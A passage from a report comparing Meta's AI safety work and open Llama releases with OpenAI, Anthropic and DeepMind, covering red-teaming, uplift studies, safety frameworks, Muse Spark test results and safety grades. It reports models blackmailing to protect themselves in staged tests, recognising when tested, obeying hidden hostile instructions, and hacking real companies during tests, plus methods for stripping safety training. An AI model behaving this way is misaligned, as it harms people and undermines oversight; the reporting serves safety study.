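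| Text and tokens | CCNet, fastText, RoBERTa-based filters | Most of Llama 3's tokens (OpenAI) | Common Crawl, C4, Wikipedia, books |
| Chat training | 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 | RLHF and PPO, about 356,000 comparisons | Direct preference optimization (Stanford), instruction tuning (Google) |
| Software and machines | PyTorch, FSDP, data centres | None | Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's work on splitting models |
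| Proof that people wanted a chatbot | None | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | None |

Of the work Meta took from other labs, the scaling research would have been the easiest to do itself. Touvron and colleagues cited a 2017 paper by Joel Hestness and others at Baidu that had found power laws before OpenAI did, and Facebook's RoBERTa had shown in 2019 that BERT needed much more training. The experiments also needed little compute. In DeepMind's tests at fixed budgets, the largest runs used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a hundredth of GPT-3's compute. Facebook could have run them at any time after 2019 but did not, and the LLaMA team started from DeepMind's results. Google owned DeepMind and paid for that research, so it was not purely the product of founders who worried about AGI.

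RLHF would have been harder to replace, and it owes more to such worries. Christiano studied it as a way to teach machines goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down, a central problem in alignment. Google's instruction tuning, which Meta tried briefly with LLaMA, would have given Meta a usable assistant without RLHF. But Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2 above ChatGPT only after the third round of RLHF.

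ChatGPT showed Meta that people wanted a chatbot, and this affected Meta's spending and organisation more than anything else it took from other labs. Google had already built a chatbot and might eventually have shown the same thing, but it was still testing Bard when Meta released LLaMA (Fortune, 2023), and had rushed Bard out in response to ChatGPT.

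## What safety work did Meta do while its leaders dismissed extinction risk?

While LeCun and Zuckerberg were telling the public not to fear extinction, Meta's researchers were testing its models for more ordinary harms, and later for a few extreme ones. Before Llama 2, they mostly measured toxic text, bias and false statements. They tested much more in 2023, when Meta was preparing to release Llama 2 to almost anyone.

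### Red-teaming Llama 2

Touvron and colleagues organised red-teaming for Llama 2, in which people tried to make the model misbehave so that its developers could fix the weaknesses. More than 350 people took part, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. They asked it for help with crimes such as human trafficking, for sexual content, and for medical or financial advice that only a professional should give. Meta trained the model on what they found and had them try again.

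The team measured progress by how many prompts per person per hour drew an answer that broke Meta's rules. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Each new version also refused about 90% of the prompts that had worked on the previous one. Part of the improvement may have come from testers running out of ideas, and they checked only the model's answers in English.

The testers also checked whether Llama 2 could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues called the findings marginal but gave no figures.

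Red-teaming mainly measures how reliably a model refuses. That is less useful for an open model, because anyone with the weights can retrain it to stop refusing. Meta also needed to know whether a model's knowledge would help an attacker, and tried to find out for Llama 3.

### Did Llama 3 help people plan attacks?

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model. Meta ran two before it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports both.

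The participants in the cyberattack study were 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in attacking computer systems and half novices. They first tried a simulated hacking challenge with internet access but without Llama, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both. Neither group got significantly further through the stages of an attack with the 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

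Everyone used the model second, after some practice, which should have made it look more helpful than it was, so the lack of improvement is more convincing. But Meta had to judge for itself that the two challenges were equally hard, and a harder second challenge could have hidden a benefit. In a separate test, the model worked alone on simulated ransomware attacks. It found some weaknesses but failed every time it tried to exploit them.

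In the chemical and biological study, teams of two spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams could use the internet, and the others could also use Llama 3 with web search, a tool for running code, and a library of hundreds of scientific papers. Specialists then scored each plan on measures such as scientific accuracy and probability of success.

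Teams with Llama did not score significantly higher, whether the researchers looked at all the teams together or separated them by model or by type of weapon. Meta concluded that releasing the models posed a low risk of helping with such attacks.

Studies like these can miss a modest effect, and people who write a good plan may not be able to carry it out. But Meta was doing much the same work as OpenAI, a lab motivated by concern about risk, and not long after it. OpenAI had published a biological uplift study of GPT-4 in January 2024, with 100 participants, and found a slight gain that could have been due to chance.

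### The first framework

In May 2024 Meta joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The companies promised to publish, before the next summit, how they would decide that a model was too dangerous to build or release. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before that summit opened in Paris, and presented it as in line with the Seoul commitments.

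The risk-motivated labs had done this earlier. METR introduced the idea of such a policy in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic became the first developer to try one that September. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, so Meta was 17 months behind Anthropic and nine months behind DeepMind.

Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but left out loss of control. The first policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had all included some version of it, such as a model acting or copying itself without human help. The omission matches what LeCun and Zuckerberg believed at the time. Meta may also have left it out because it wanted to include only dangers it could test for, and researchers had no agreed way to test for loss of control.

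The framework set three levels of risk. Meta would stop developing a model at the "critical" level, would not release one at the "high" level, and could release the rest. The main standard for the upper levels was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. This standard was hard to meet, because a model that gave attackers real help would not meet it if they could get the same help from a competitor's model or a skilled accomplice.

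The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, called the thresholds ambiguous and narrow in its critique *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*. The group also pointed out that nothing in US law required Meta to keep its promises. This changed in January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act began requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

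### The 2026 framework

Meta replaced the framework on 7 April 2026. The new version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is 44 pages long and covers three domains:

| Domain | What Meta wants to prevent | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cheap attacks that cause mass casualties or heavy financial losses, automated exploitation of serious software flaws, scams on a huge scale | Solving 75% of the simple hacking puzzles in any category, with ten tries at each, leads to harder tests |
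| Chemical and biological | Weapons in the hands of people who couldn't otherwise make them, and new kinds of biological weapon | After safeguards, at least 80% refusals or safe answers on one set of dangerous biology questions, and 40% when users try to get round the safeguards |
| Loss of control | Losing the ability to judge a model's safety before release, or to monitor it in use | Consistently completing software tasks that take a professional two hours leads to harder tests |

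The numbers are examples that Meta expects to revise, and some are lenient. A model could give unsafe answers to 60% of the questions from users trying to bypass its safeguards and still meet the example limit for biology.

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people lose, and cannot feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down a powerful AI system. It assumes that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize" if a system stopped performing as intended, though it doesn't try to list the disasters that could follow. This is very different from LeCun's position, and Meta published it about four months after he left. However, several of the possibilities that worry researchers most are still only topics for further study, including a model that copies itself out of Meta's computers, one that acquires money or computing power, and people who come to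 depend on AI too much to oversee it.

The framework keeps the three levels of risk but changes what Meta must do at each:

| Level | How a model reaches it now | Rule in 2025 | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Developing it further could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or releasing it could uniquely enable one and no safeguard is enough | Stop | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |
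| High | Releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Do not release | Release only after tested safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
| Moderate or lower | It has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute | Release | Release |

These changes should put more models in the upper levels, because a model now only has to be a material factor in a catastrophe, not the essential one. But no level requires Meta to stop any more, and Meta doesn't give a number for how much risk it would accept during development. At the critical level it must also restrict access to the weights, but only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The old rule was stricter as written, though its standard was so hard to meet that Meta might never have had to apply it.

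Meta also promised to publish a report with each frontier model, which the first framework had not required. Each report must cover Meta's tests, safeguards and reasons for releasing the model. Meta must update the report promptly if the risk changes materially, for example after a major incident. It will also publish a description of how it wants its models to behave, including whether they accept being shut down, and will test them against it. Meta will send the authorities summaries, "as appropriate", of the risks from models it uses internally.

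A model counts as frontier if it is likely to be more capable in one of the three domains than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, or if Meta trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations. Training Llama 3.1 405B had taken less than 40% of that.

### Who decides?

The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a risk level to a model before it has safeguards. They then review the safeguards and can ask for more tests, require changes or approve the release. The Chief AI Officer supervises the director and must approve every release.

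Alexandr Wang, the Chief AI Officer, also runs the division that builds the models, so he is responsible both for shipping competitive models and for judging whether they are safe enough to ship. The director reports to Wang and so can't easily act as a check on him. Meta's board oversees compliance and another internal team periodically reviews risk management, but under the framework, neither has a vote on a particular release.

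Wang's fears about superintelligence may make him more careful than another executive would be. But a framework is supposed to work no matter who holds the job, and a successor with LeCun's opinions would have the same powers.

### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Muse Spark was the first model Meta released under the new rules. On 8 April 2026, Meta announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* that its tests had confirmed the model was not autonomous enough to pose loss-of-control risks. The full results are in the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April. Meta published similar documents for two later versions. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a version that sets several agents to work on one problem, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers an improved model that outside developers could build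 into their own software.

| Model | Report | Chemical and biological, before safeguards | Cybersecurity, before safeguards | Loss of control | All domains, after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 28 April | Probably high | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | 3 June | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
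| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | High | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

Meta rated Muse Spark "high" for chemical and biological risk because it could not rule out that the model would contribute to an attack. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to detect people who kept making them. The 2025 rules would have barred the release of a high-risk model, but Meta might not have rated Muse Spark high under them.

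The cybersecurity rating changed because the model got better at hacking. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the problems on Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, on the first attempt. Ten weeks later Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9%.

Meta compared Muse Spark 1.1 with three competing models on many tests. All the figures in this table are percentages:

| Test | Safer score | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
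|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous biology requests | Higher | 98.0 | 97.7 | 69.2 | 94.9 | 57.7 |
| Giving forbidden answers to users who try to trick it | Lower | 25.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 51.0 |
| Obeying hostile instructions hidden in documents or web pages | Lower | 11.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Taking harmful actions in staged workplace scenarios | Lower | 47.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.6 |

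On these tests, Meta's model was about as safe as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, even though a sceptic ran Meta. Gemini, which comes from a lab whose founders worried about AGI, did worst on three of them. But Meta chose the tests, and a developer can train its model to fix the weaknesses it chooses to measure. A high refusal rate also makes a model less useful, for example to a biologist if it refuses every question about viruses.

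The last row, a test called Agentic Misalignment, puts a model in situations where it can harm someone to protect itself or its goals, for example through blackmail. Muse Spark scored 47.7%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Meta's example limit for models with certain abilities is 50%. Meta published that limit a day before it announced Muse Spark's safety results, so outsiders cannot tell whether it chose the number before or after it had the score. Either way, the improvement to 1.1% suggests that Meta took the problem seriously.

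Apollo Research, an outside AI safety organisation, also tested Muse Spark and found that it recognised when it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had examined before.

Meta also used PropensityBench, which gives a model simulated access to dangerous tools and measures how often it chooses them under pressure. In its 5,874 scenarios, a model might, for instance, override an industrial safety warning to save time. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* reports that Muse Spark was less inclined to take such actions than the leading models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Meta ran the test itself and the university developed the benchmark with Scale AI, which Wang used to run and Meta partly owns.

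### A test that reached a real company

In August 2026 Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold) identified the model as Muse Spark. Irregular, a testing company hired by Meta, had set up the test wrongly and left the model with internet access. The model then exploited a weakness in the other company's service (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*).

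Meta's confirmation followed similar admissions from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations (Fortune, 2026). Google later admitted that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular, according to a news story that Willison (2026) linked to. Labs with very different opinions about AI risk had made much the same mistake, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the best known for believing in the danger.

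Meta reserves the term "loss of control" for situations that people cannot feasibly reverse, and it regained control of its model, so the incident doesn't show that its loss-of-control rating was wrong. But the model did get out of its test environment and into somebody else's systems, which is close to the failure of containment that Meta's framework leaves for future research. Ortutay reported that Meta was investigating and would publish a report. Meta's framework also requires it to update a model's safety report after a major incident.

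### How outsiders grade the labs

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. The panel uses the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* reported the first results, from 2024. The later scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

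| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Meta's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | C (2.13) | D+ (1.32) | D+ (1.55) | F (0.65) | 6th of 6 |
| December 2025 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) | D (1.10) | 6th of 8 |
| July 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | 4th of 9 |

Meta has improved in each of these editions but stayed below all three risk-motivated labs. Its 2026 score equals OpenAI's 2024 score, though the institute has since changed some of the criteria. Meta's rise from sixth to fourth place looks better than it is, because its score went up by only 0.22 while the scores of xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai, which had both been just ahead of it, fell.

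The grades for each area in July 2026 show where the difference lies:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |

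Meta's best grade was for its framework, not far behind Google DeepMind's. Its worst was for existential safety, which covers a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI and its research on the problem. The panel also thought Meta had a reasonable policy on whistleblowers but undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent.

The institute recommended that Meta set up audits of its framework. It also complained that OpenAI's leaders could override the company's safety advisory group, and that it was unclear who at DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Meta's concentration of power in one executive is therefore an extreme form of a common arrangement.

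The index isn't neutral in the dispute between LeCun and his critics. Tegmark, who debated him in Toronto, is the institute's president, and Russell, who argued with him over the coffee robot, is one of the seven panellists. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. A company whose leaders don't share the critics' fears will lose some marks for that reason alone. But this can't explain Meta's D- for current harms, which covers privacy, performance on safety benchmarks and real incidents. The panel finished collecting evidence on 3 June, before Meta published the improved results for Muse Spark 1.1 and disclosed the hacking incident.

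### Did the leaders' scepticism make the difference?

Meta's record up to 2025 fits the view that its leaders' scepticism led to weaker and later safeguards. Its safety framework came more than a year after Anthropic's and OpenAI's and left out the risk its leaders didn't believe in. In July 2025 Meta also refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed.

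Meta had a partial excuse, because its models were behind the best ones for most of this period, and a dangerous model would probably have come from OpenAI or Anthropic first. But unlike them, Meta could not withdraw its models after releasing them, which was a reason to start testing earlier than they did.

Outside pressure more easily explains the 2026 framework. Like the framework, California's law uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The law requires companies to tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use internally, protects employees who report such dangers, and counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a catastrophic risk. Meta added provisions on all these points in April 2026, three months after the law took effect. The Future of Life Institute also noticed that five companies, including Meta, had published or expanded their frameworks as American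 and European deadlines approached. European law still affects Meta's choices. When the company announced Muse Wonder in October, Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that it had not said whether it would publish the weights, a decision that would determine how it filed in Europe.

Meta's removal of the word "Stop" was part of a general retreat that included the labs whose founders had worried most about AI risk. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, in some cases because competitors might not pause. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

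Meta probably had its customers in mind too. It cut the success rate of hidden hostile instructions from 11.9% to 0.7% in the version it first sold to outside developers, who would not want an agent that strangers could hijack. In October, Meta promoted safeguards for agents that act on a user's behalf (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*).

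Meta's leadership changed in the same period, which makes it harder to credit law and customers. Wang had written about loss of control before he joined, and he might have added it to the framework without any law. But the law better explains the framework's contents, because they closely match California's requirements. Wang's arrival may better explain why Meta tested for loss of control in much more detail than the law required.

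Even if outside pressure explains most of the change, people who feared AGI helped to create that pressure. Meta adopted a type of policy that METR had proposed and Anthropic had adopted first. METR counted twelve developers with such policies, including Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada, three companies not known for fearing AGI. Once a few labs had published their policies, governments could ask all developers to do the same.

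The leaders' opinions probably matter most for safety work that no law or customer demands. The panel now judges Meta's framework nearly as good as DeepMind's, but still gives Meta an F for existential safety. Few customers will ask Meta how it plans to control a machine far more capable than people, and California's law requires companies to manage the risks of their current models but not to research that problem. The labs motivated by AI risk do only somewhat better on existential safety, with two D+ grades and a D.

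## Did Llama's open releases speed AI up more than the risk-motivated labs did?

Critics of Meta's safety work also object that giving away Llama's weights sped AI up for everyone, including careless developers and hostile governments. But OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic also sped AI up while warning about its risks.

A developer can speed AI up by improving the best models, spreading existing abilities to more people, attracting money and competitors, or giving outsiders better material for research, some of it on safety. A release may do a lot of one and little of another. For example, a free copy of last year's best model spreads AI without improving today's best model.

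### The leak and the first cheap copies

For about a week, Meta controlled who could use LLaMA. By early March 2023, someone had posted the weights on the message board 4chan. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) cites Vice's view that this was the first time a major tech firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta said it would continue with open research.

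On 11 March the programmer Willison ran the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on a MacBook Pro using llama.cpp, by Georgi Gerganov. The program rounds each parameter from 16 bits to 4, which shrank the model from 13.5 gigabytes to about 4. Others ran it on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, though very slowly. Rounding can make a model less accurate, and on 13 March Willison (2023) wrote in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that he had not yet seen a good comparison of the two versions.

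LLaMA was still awkward to use, because Meta had not trained it to follow instructions. At Stanford, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, showed how cheaply outsiders could fix this:

1. They started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written.
2. They showed some of these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, and had it write 52,000 more. This cost less than $500.
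3. They trained the smallest LLaMA on the new examples for three hours on eight A100 GPUs, which cost less than $100.

Five of the students then compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test was small and covered only single replies to everyday requests, such as writing emails and social media posts. That May, researchers at Berkeley found that models trained this way copied ChatGPT's style much better than its accuracy.

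The $600 also leaves out the cost of pretraining. Meta used about 82,000 GPU-hours to pretrain the smallest LLaMA, and Alpaca's extra training took 24. Alpaca also depended on OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which wrote nearly all of its training examples. So the best-known case of Llama spreading AI cheaply also partly spread OpenAI's work, against OpenAI's terms of use, which forbade customers to develop competing models. Taori and colleagues allowed only academic use of Alpaca, and they soon took down their public demo because of its cost and weak content filters.

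### How widely did people use Llama?

Llama 2, released in July 2023, came with a licence that allowed commercial use by all but the largest companies. Researchers have since tracked its use on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, by counting downloads and derivatives, which are models made by training an existing one further.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models. Llama was the most popular base for derivatives in the second half of 2024, but Alibaba's Qwen then overtook it on every measure. The last two rows of the table are Hugging Face's own counts, taken from its report *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* and a later report quoted by Constellation Research.

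| Measure | Date | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new derivatives | August 2024 | 44% | Not given |
| Share of new derivatives | February 2026 | 11% | 69% |
| Total downloads since November 2023 | September 2025 | 324 million | 325 million |
| Total downloads since November 2023 | March 2026 | 476 million | 942 million |
| Total derivatives | Mid-2025 | 27,000 | 113,000 |
| Total derivatives | August 2026 | About 32,000 | 151,000 |

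Llama's decline looks even steeper on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. In January 2025 Meta's models handled 37.4% of the text sent to leading open models there. A year later their share was zero, but OpenRouter's figures cover only the ten most used open models each month, so Llama may still have had some use.

Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use a model. Automated tests can download the same small model thousands of times, while a bank that installs a model on its own servers may add only one download. Lambert and Brand think the trends are still sound, because the other data they found move in the same direction. But the totals depend heavily on the method. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone, which is more than Lambert and Brand counted for all Llama models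 over more than two years. Zuckerberg had announced a billion by March 2025. In August 2026, Alibaba likewise claimed 3 billion downloads for its Qwen models, when Hugging Face had counted about 2 billion for the year, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Hugging Face's count for Meta over the same period was 227 million (Fortune, 2026).

The other way to measure spread is how soon outsiders can download a model as good as the best closed one. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, put the lag at three months in October 2025 and about four months in May 2026. In hacking ability, open models trailed by six or seven months as of October 2026. Epoch AI also found that models small enough to run on a home computer's GPU match the frontier within a year or less.

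These estimates of the lag could be too long or too short. The post *How far behind are open models?* measures the lag by when models first pass a given score, and warns that the first model to do so may have been partly lucky. If testers try more closed models than open ones, closed models have more chances to pass early by luck, which makes the lag look longer than it is. But Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are more reliable and useful than open ones with similar scores, so the true lag may be longer than estimated.

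Meta did little to keep the lag short in this period, as it released no new general-purpose Llama after April 2025 and Chinese developers made most of the best open models. If Meta had never opened Llama, people who wanted a capable model of their own would probably have waited some months for Mistral or Qwen, which both came out in the second half of 2023. Those models might have been worse or had stricter licences without competition from Llama.

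OpenAI gave many more people access to a language model than Meta did by releasing Llama's weights, since anyone with a browser could use ChatGPT. Llama gave its users more control, because they could run it privately, retrain it, and keep it even if Meta changed its mind about releasing it. They could also use it in China, where OpenAI does not offer its services.

### Misuse and military use

People who control a model's weights can remove its safety training. In October 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported that they had retrained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot on one GPU for less than $200, after which it refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests. Meta's red-teaming therefore protected the public only from users who did not modify the model.

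There is less evidence about what criminals did with this freedom. According to the security company SlashNext, WormGPT, one of the first chatbots sold to criminals, ran on GPT-J, which EleutherAI released in 2021. So criminals had an open model before Llama, although a weaker one. Meta tested whether Llama 3 helped attackers and found no significant benefit.

The clearest military case comes from China. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering intelligence and helping commanders make decisions, on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta had no way to enforce it against them. How much the army gained is unclear, because the researchers had added only 100,000 military dialogues, Reuters could not establish how capable ChatBIT was, and China already had good language models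 of its own.

Days later Meta made an exception to its ban for American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. The risk-motivated labs were also opening their models to military use. OpenAI had dropped its general ban that January, and three days after Meta's announcement Anthropic said it would supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon. Unlike Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI can cut off a customer.

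The best recent evidence of danger from open weights comes from GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before users get the update, so attackers can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had done this for six Firefox releases, producing attacks that needed a single click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI was running a test, but anyone can download the model.

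Counting known cases of misuse is not a fair way to compare open and closed models. OpenAI can look through its users' accounts, ban criminals and publish reports about them, but Meta can't see what people do with Llama on their own machines, so the count will understate Llama's misuse.

### Who raised the ability of the best models?

OpenAI sped AI up much more than Meta did, and no Llama model ever led the field. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its kind, and within 18 months Naver in South Korea, AI21 Labs in Israel, and Microsoft with Nvidia had each announced a larger one. OpenAI also published its scaling laws, which let competitors estimate how much better a bigger model would be before paying for it. RLHF then turned such models into assistants that ordinary people could use.

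OpenAI did the same for reasoning models. *How far behind are open models?* found that DeepSeek's R1 reached a score 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview first passed it. DeepSeek had to work out its own training method because OpenAI had kept most of the details secret. But it could see from OpenAI's results that long written reasoning worked, and finding out whether an approach works is often the most expensive part.

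The main argument against giving OpenAI so much credit is that other companies were already building larger and larger models. In the year before GPT-3, Nvidia trained one with 8 billion parameters, Google one with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion. None of the three was founded by people who feared AGI. On that trend, somebody would have reached GPT-3's size a year or two later. It is harder to say whether they would also have noticed, as OpenAI did, that a model of that size could do new tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

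The risk-motivated labs also pushed one another. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI's leaders then rushed to release ChatGPT, partly because they had heard that Anthropic was preparing a chatbot. If that is right, Anthropic contributed to the rush even though it held back its own model. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, and its chief executive said the merger would speed up its progress.

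Llama could have improved the best models indirectly, because outsiders who worked with it also improved the tools for building and running language models. A Google engineer argued this in a memo leaked in May 2023, *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*. He thought volunteers working on LLaMA had solved in weeks problems that Google still considered open, and that Meta was the winner because they were doing its work for free. Meta did benefit from some of that work. Its list of programs that can run its newest open model includes Gerganov's llama.cpp, as well as vLLM, which Berkeley researchers developed while serving a LLaMA-based chatbot to the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could use the same ideas, but they disclose too little about their systems for anyone to measure how much they did.

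### Who drew in the money and the competitors?

ChatGPT attracted far more money than Llama did. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly of $10 billion. Private investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold that year, to $25.2 billion, while private investment in AI as a whole fell, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Google's managers had already declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, the New York Times reported in December 2022.

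OpenAI does not deserve all the credit for the generative AI boom. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, thought that the image generator Stable Diffusion had started it in August 2022, and that ChatGPT then pushed it "into over-drive". Stable Diffusion came from German academics and the company Stability AI, which released its weights openly. An open release that had nothing to do with Meta or with fear of AGI therefore helped build interest in generative AI before ChatGPT.

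Llama's largest traceable effect on investment is Mistral, a French company that makes open models. Two of its three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, co-wrote the LLaMA paper. The third, Arthur Mensch, came from DeepMind and was a lead author of the Chinchilla research, according to IBM's *What is Mistral AI?*. The company raised $105 million at its launch and $385 million that December, according to École Polytechnique (2023), where Lample and Mensch studied. Together, the two rounds were about 2% of that year's investment in generative AI.

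Mistral is hard to place in this comparison. Its founders brought knowledge from Meta and DeepMind, and they trained their own models, so they did not need Llama's weights to be open. They did benefit from having published LLaMA under their own names, which showed investors what they could do. For a while the company was very influential. Lambert and Brand found that Europe's share of new derivatives, almost all based on Mistral's models, peaked at 58% in January 2024 and had fallen to 4% by February 2026.

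Chinese labs took more directly from Llama. Alibaba wrote in the first Qwen report, in September 2023, that it had adopted LLaMA's approach and then modified it. DeepSeek's first language model, described in January 2024, also generally followed LLaMA's design. Both companies copied the recipe in Meta's paper but trained their own parameters. Meta had invented few of the techniques in that recipe, but it had shown that they worked together, which saved the Chinese labs some expensive experiments. By May 2024, DeepSeek had moved on to a new form of attention and a mixture of experts.

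Llama seems to have had less influence on China's turn towards open release. Hugging Face (2026) dates that turn to DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. Baidu went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent each increased their releases eight- or ninefold. DeepSeek did make some use of Llama. Of the six smaller models it released with R1, two were Llama models trained on R1's answers and the other four were Qwen models.

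Cheap copies could in theory slow the frontier. If anyone can imitate an expensive model for a few hundred dollars, investors have less reason to pay for the next one. Eliezer Yudkowsky saw Alpaca as a threat to companies like OpenAI for this sort of reason, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*. That has not happened so far. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue, then running at more than $65 billion a year. But they date this to the summer of 2026 and say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1. Investors may only now be facing the threat that Yudkowsky expected three years earlier.

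### Who helped outside researchers more?

The risk-motivated labs did more to speed AI up until about 2023, and Meta's open releases did more after that. The labs had published the results that mattered most to outsiders, including the scaling laws, Chinchilla and RLHF. But when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave no details of the model's size, data or training, citing competition and safety. Meta then became the best source of such information among American companies with a model near the frontier. Its paper on Llama 3 describes in detail the data, the failures during training and the choice of model size.

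Safety researchers also need weights, because many experiments involve looking inside a model or changing it. In July 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere used Vicuna, a chatbot based on LLaMA, to search automatically for strings of odd characters that make a model answer harmful requests. The strings also worked on closed models, succeeding up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though only 2.1% of the time against Claude 2. Outsiders could not have run this search directly on ChatGPT, because it requires gradients, which they can't calculate without the weights.

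In 2024 another group studied 13 open chat models, including Llama models, and found that each one's tendency to refuse depended largely on a single direction in its internal vectors. Erasing that direction stopped the model from refusing. The finding is useful evidence of how shallow safety training can be, but it also gives people a quick way to remove that training. Taori and colleagues had already accepted that releasing Alpaca's recipe would help bad actors, but they thought it would also help academics find defences.

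Without Llama, researchers would still have had other models. EleutherAI released a family called Pythia in April 2023 for studying how models learn, and researchers could apply for access to Meta's own OPT. These were much weaker than the chatbots people were using, so researchers would have learned less about ChatGPT from them. By 2024, they could have used Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemma for most of what they did with Llama.

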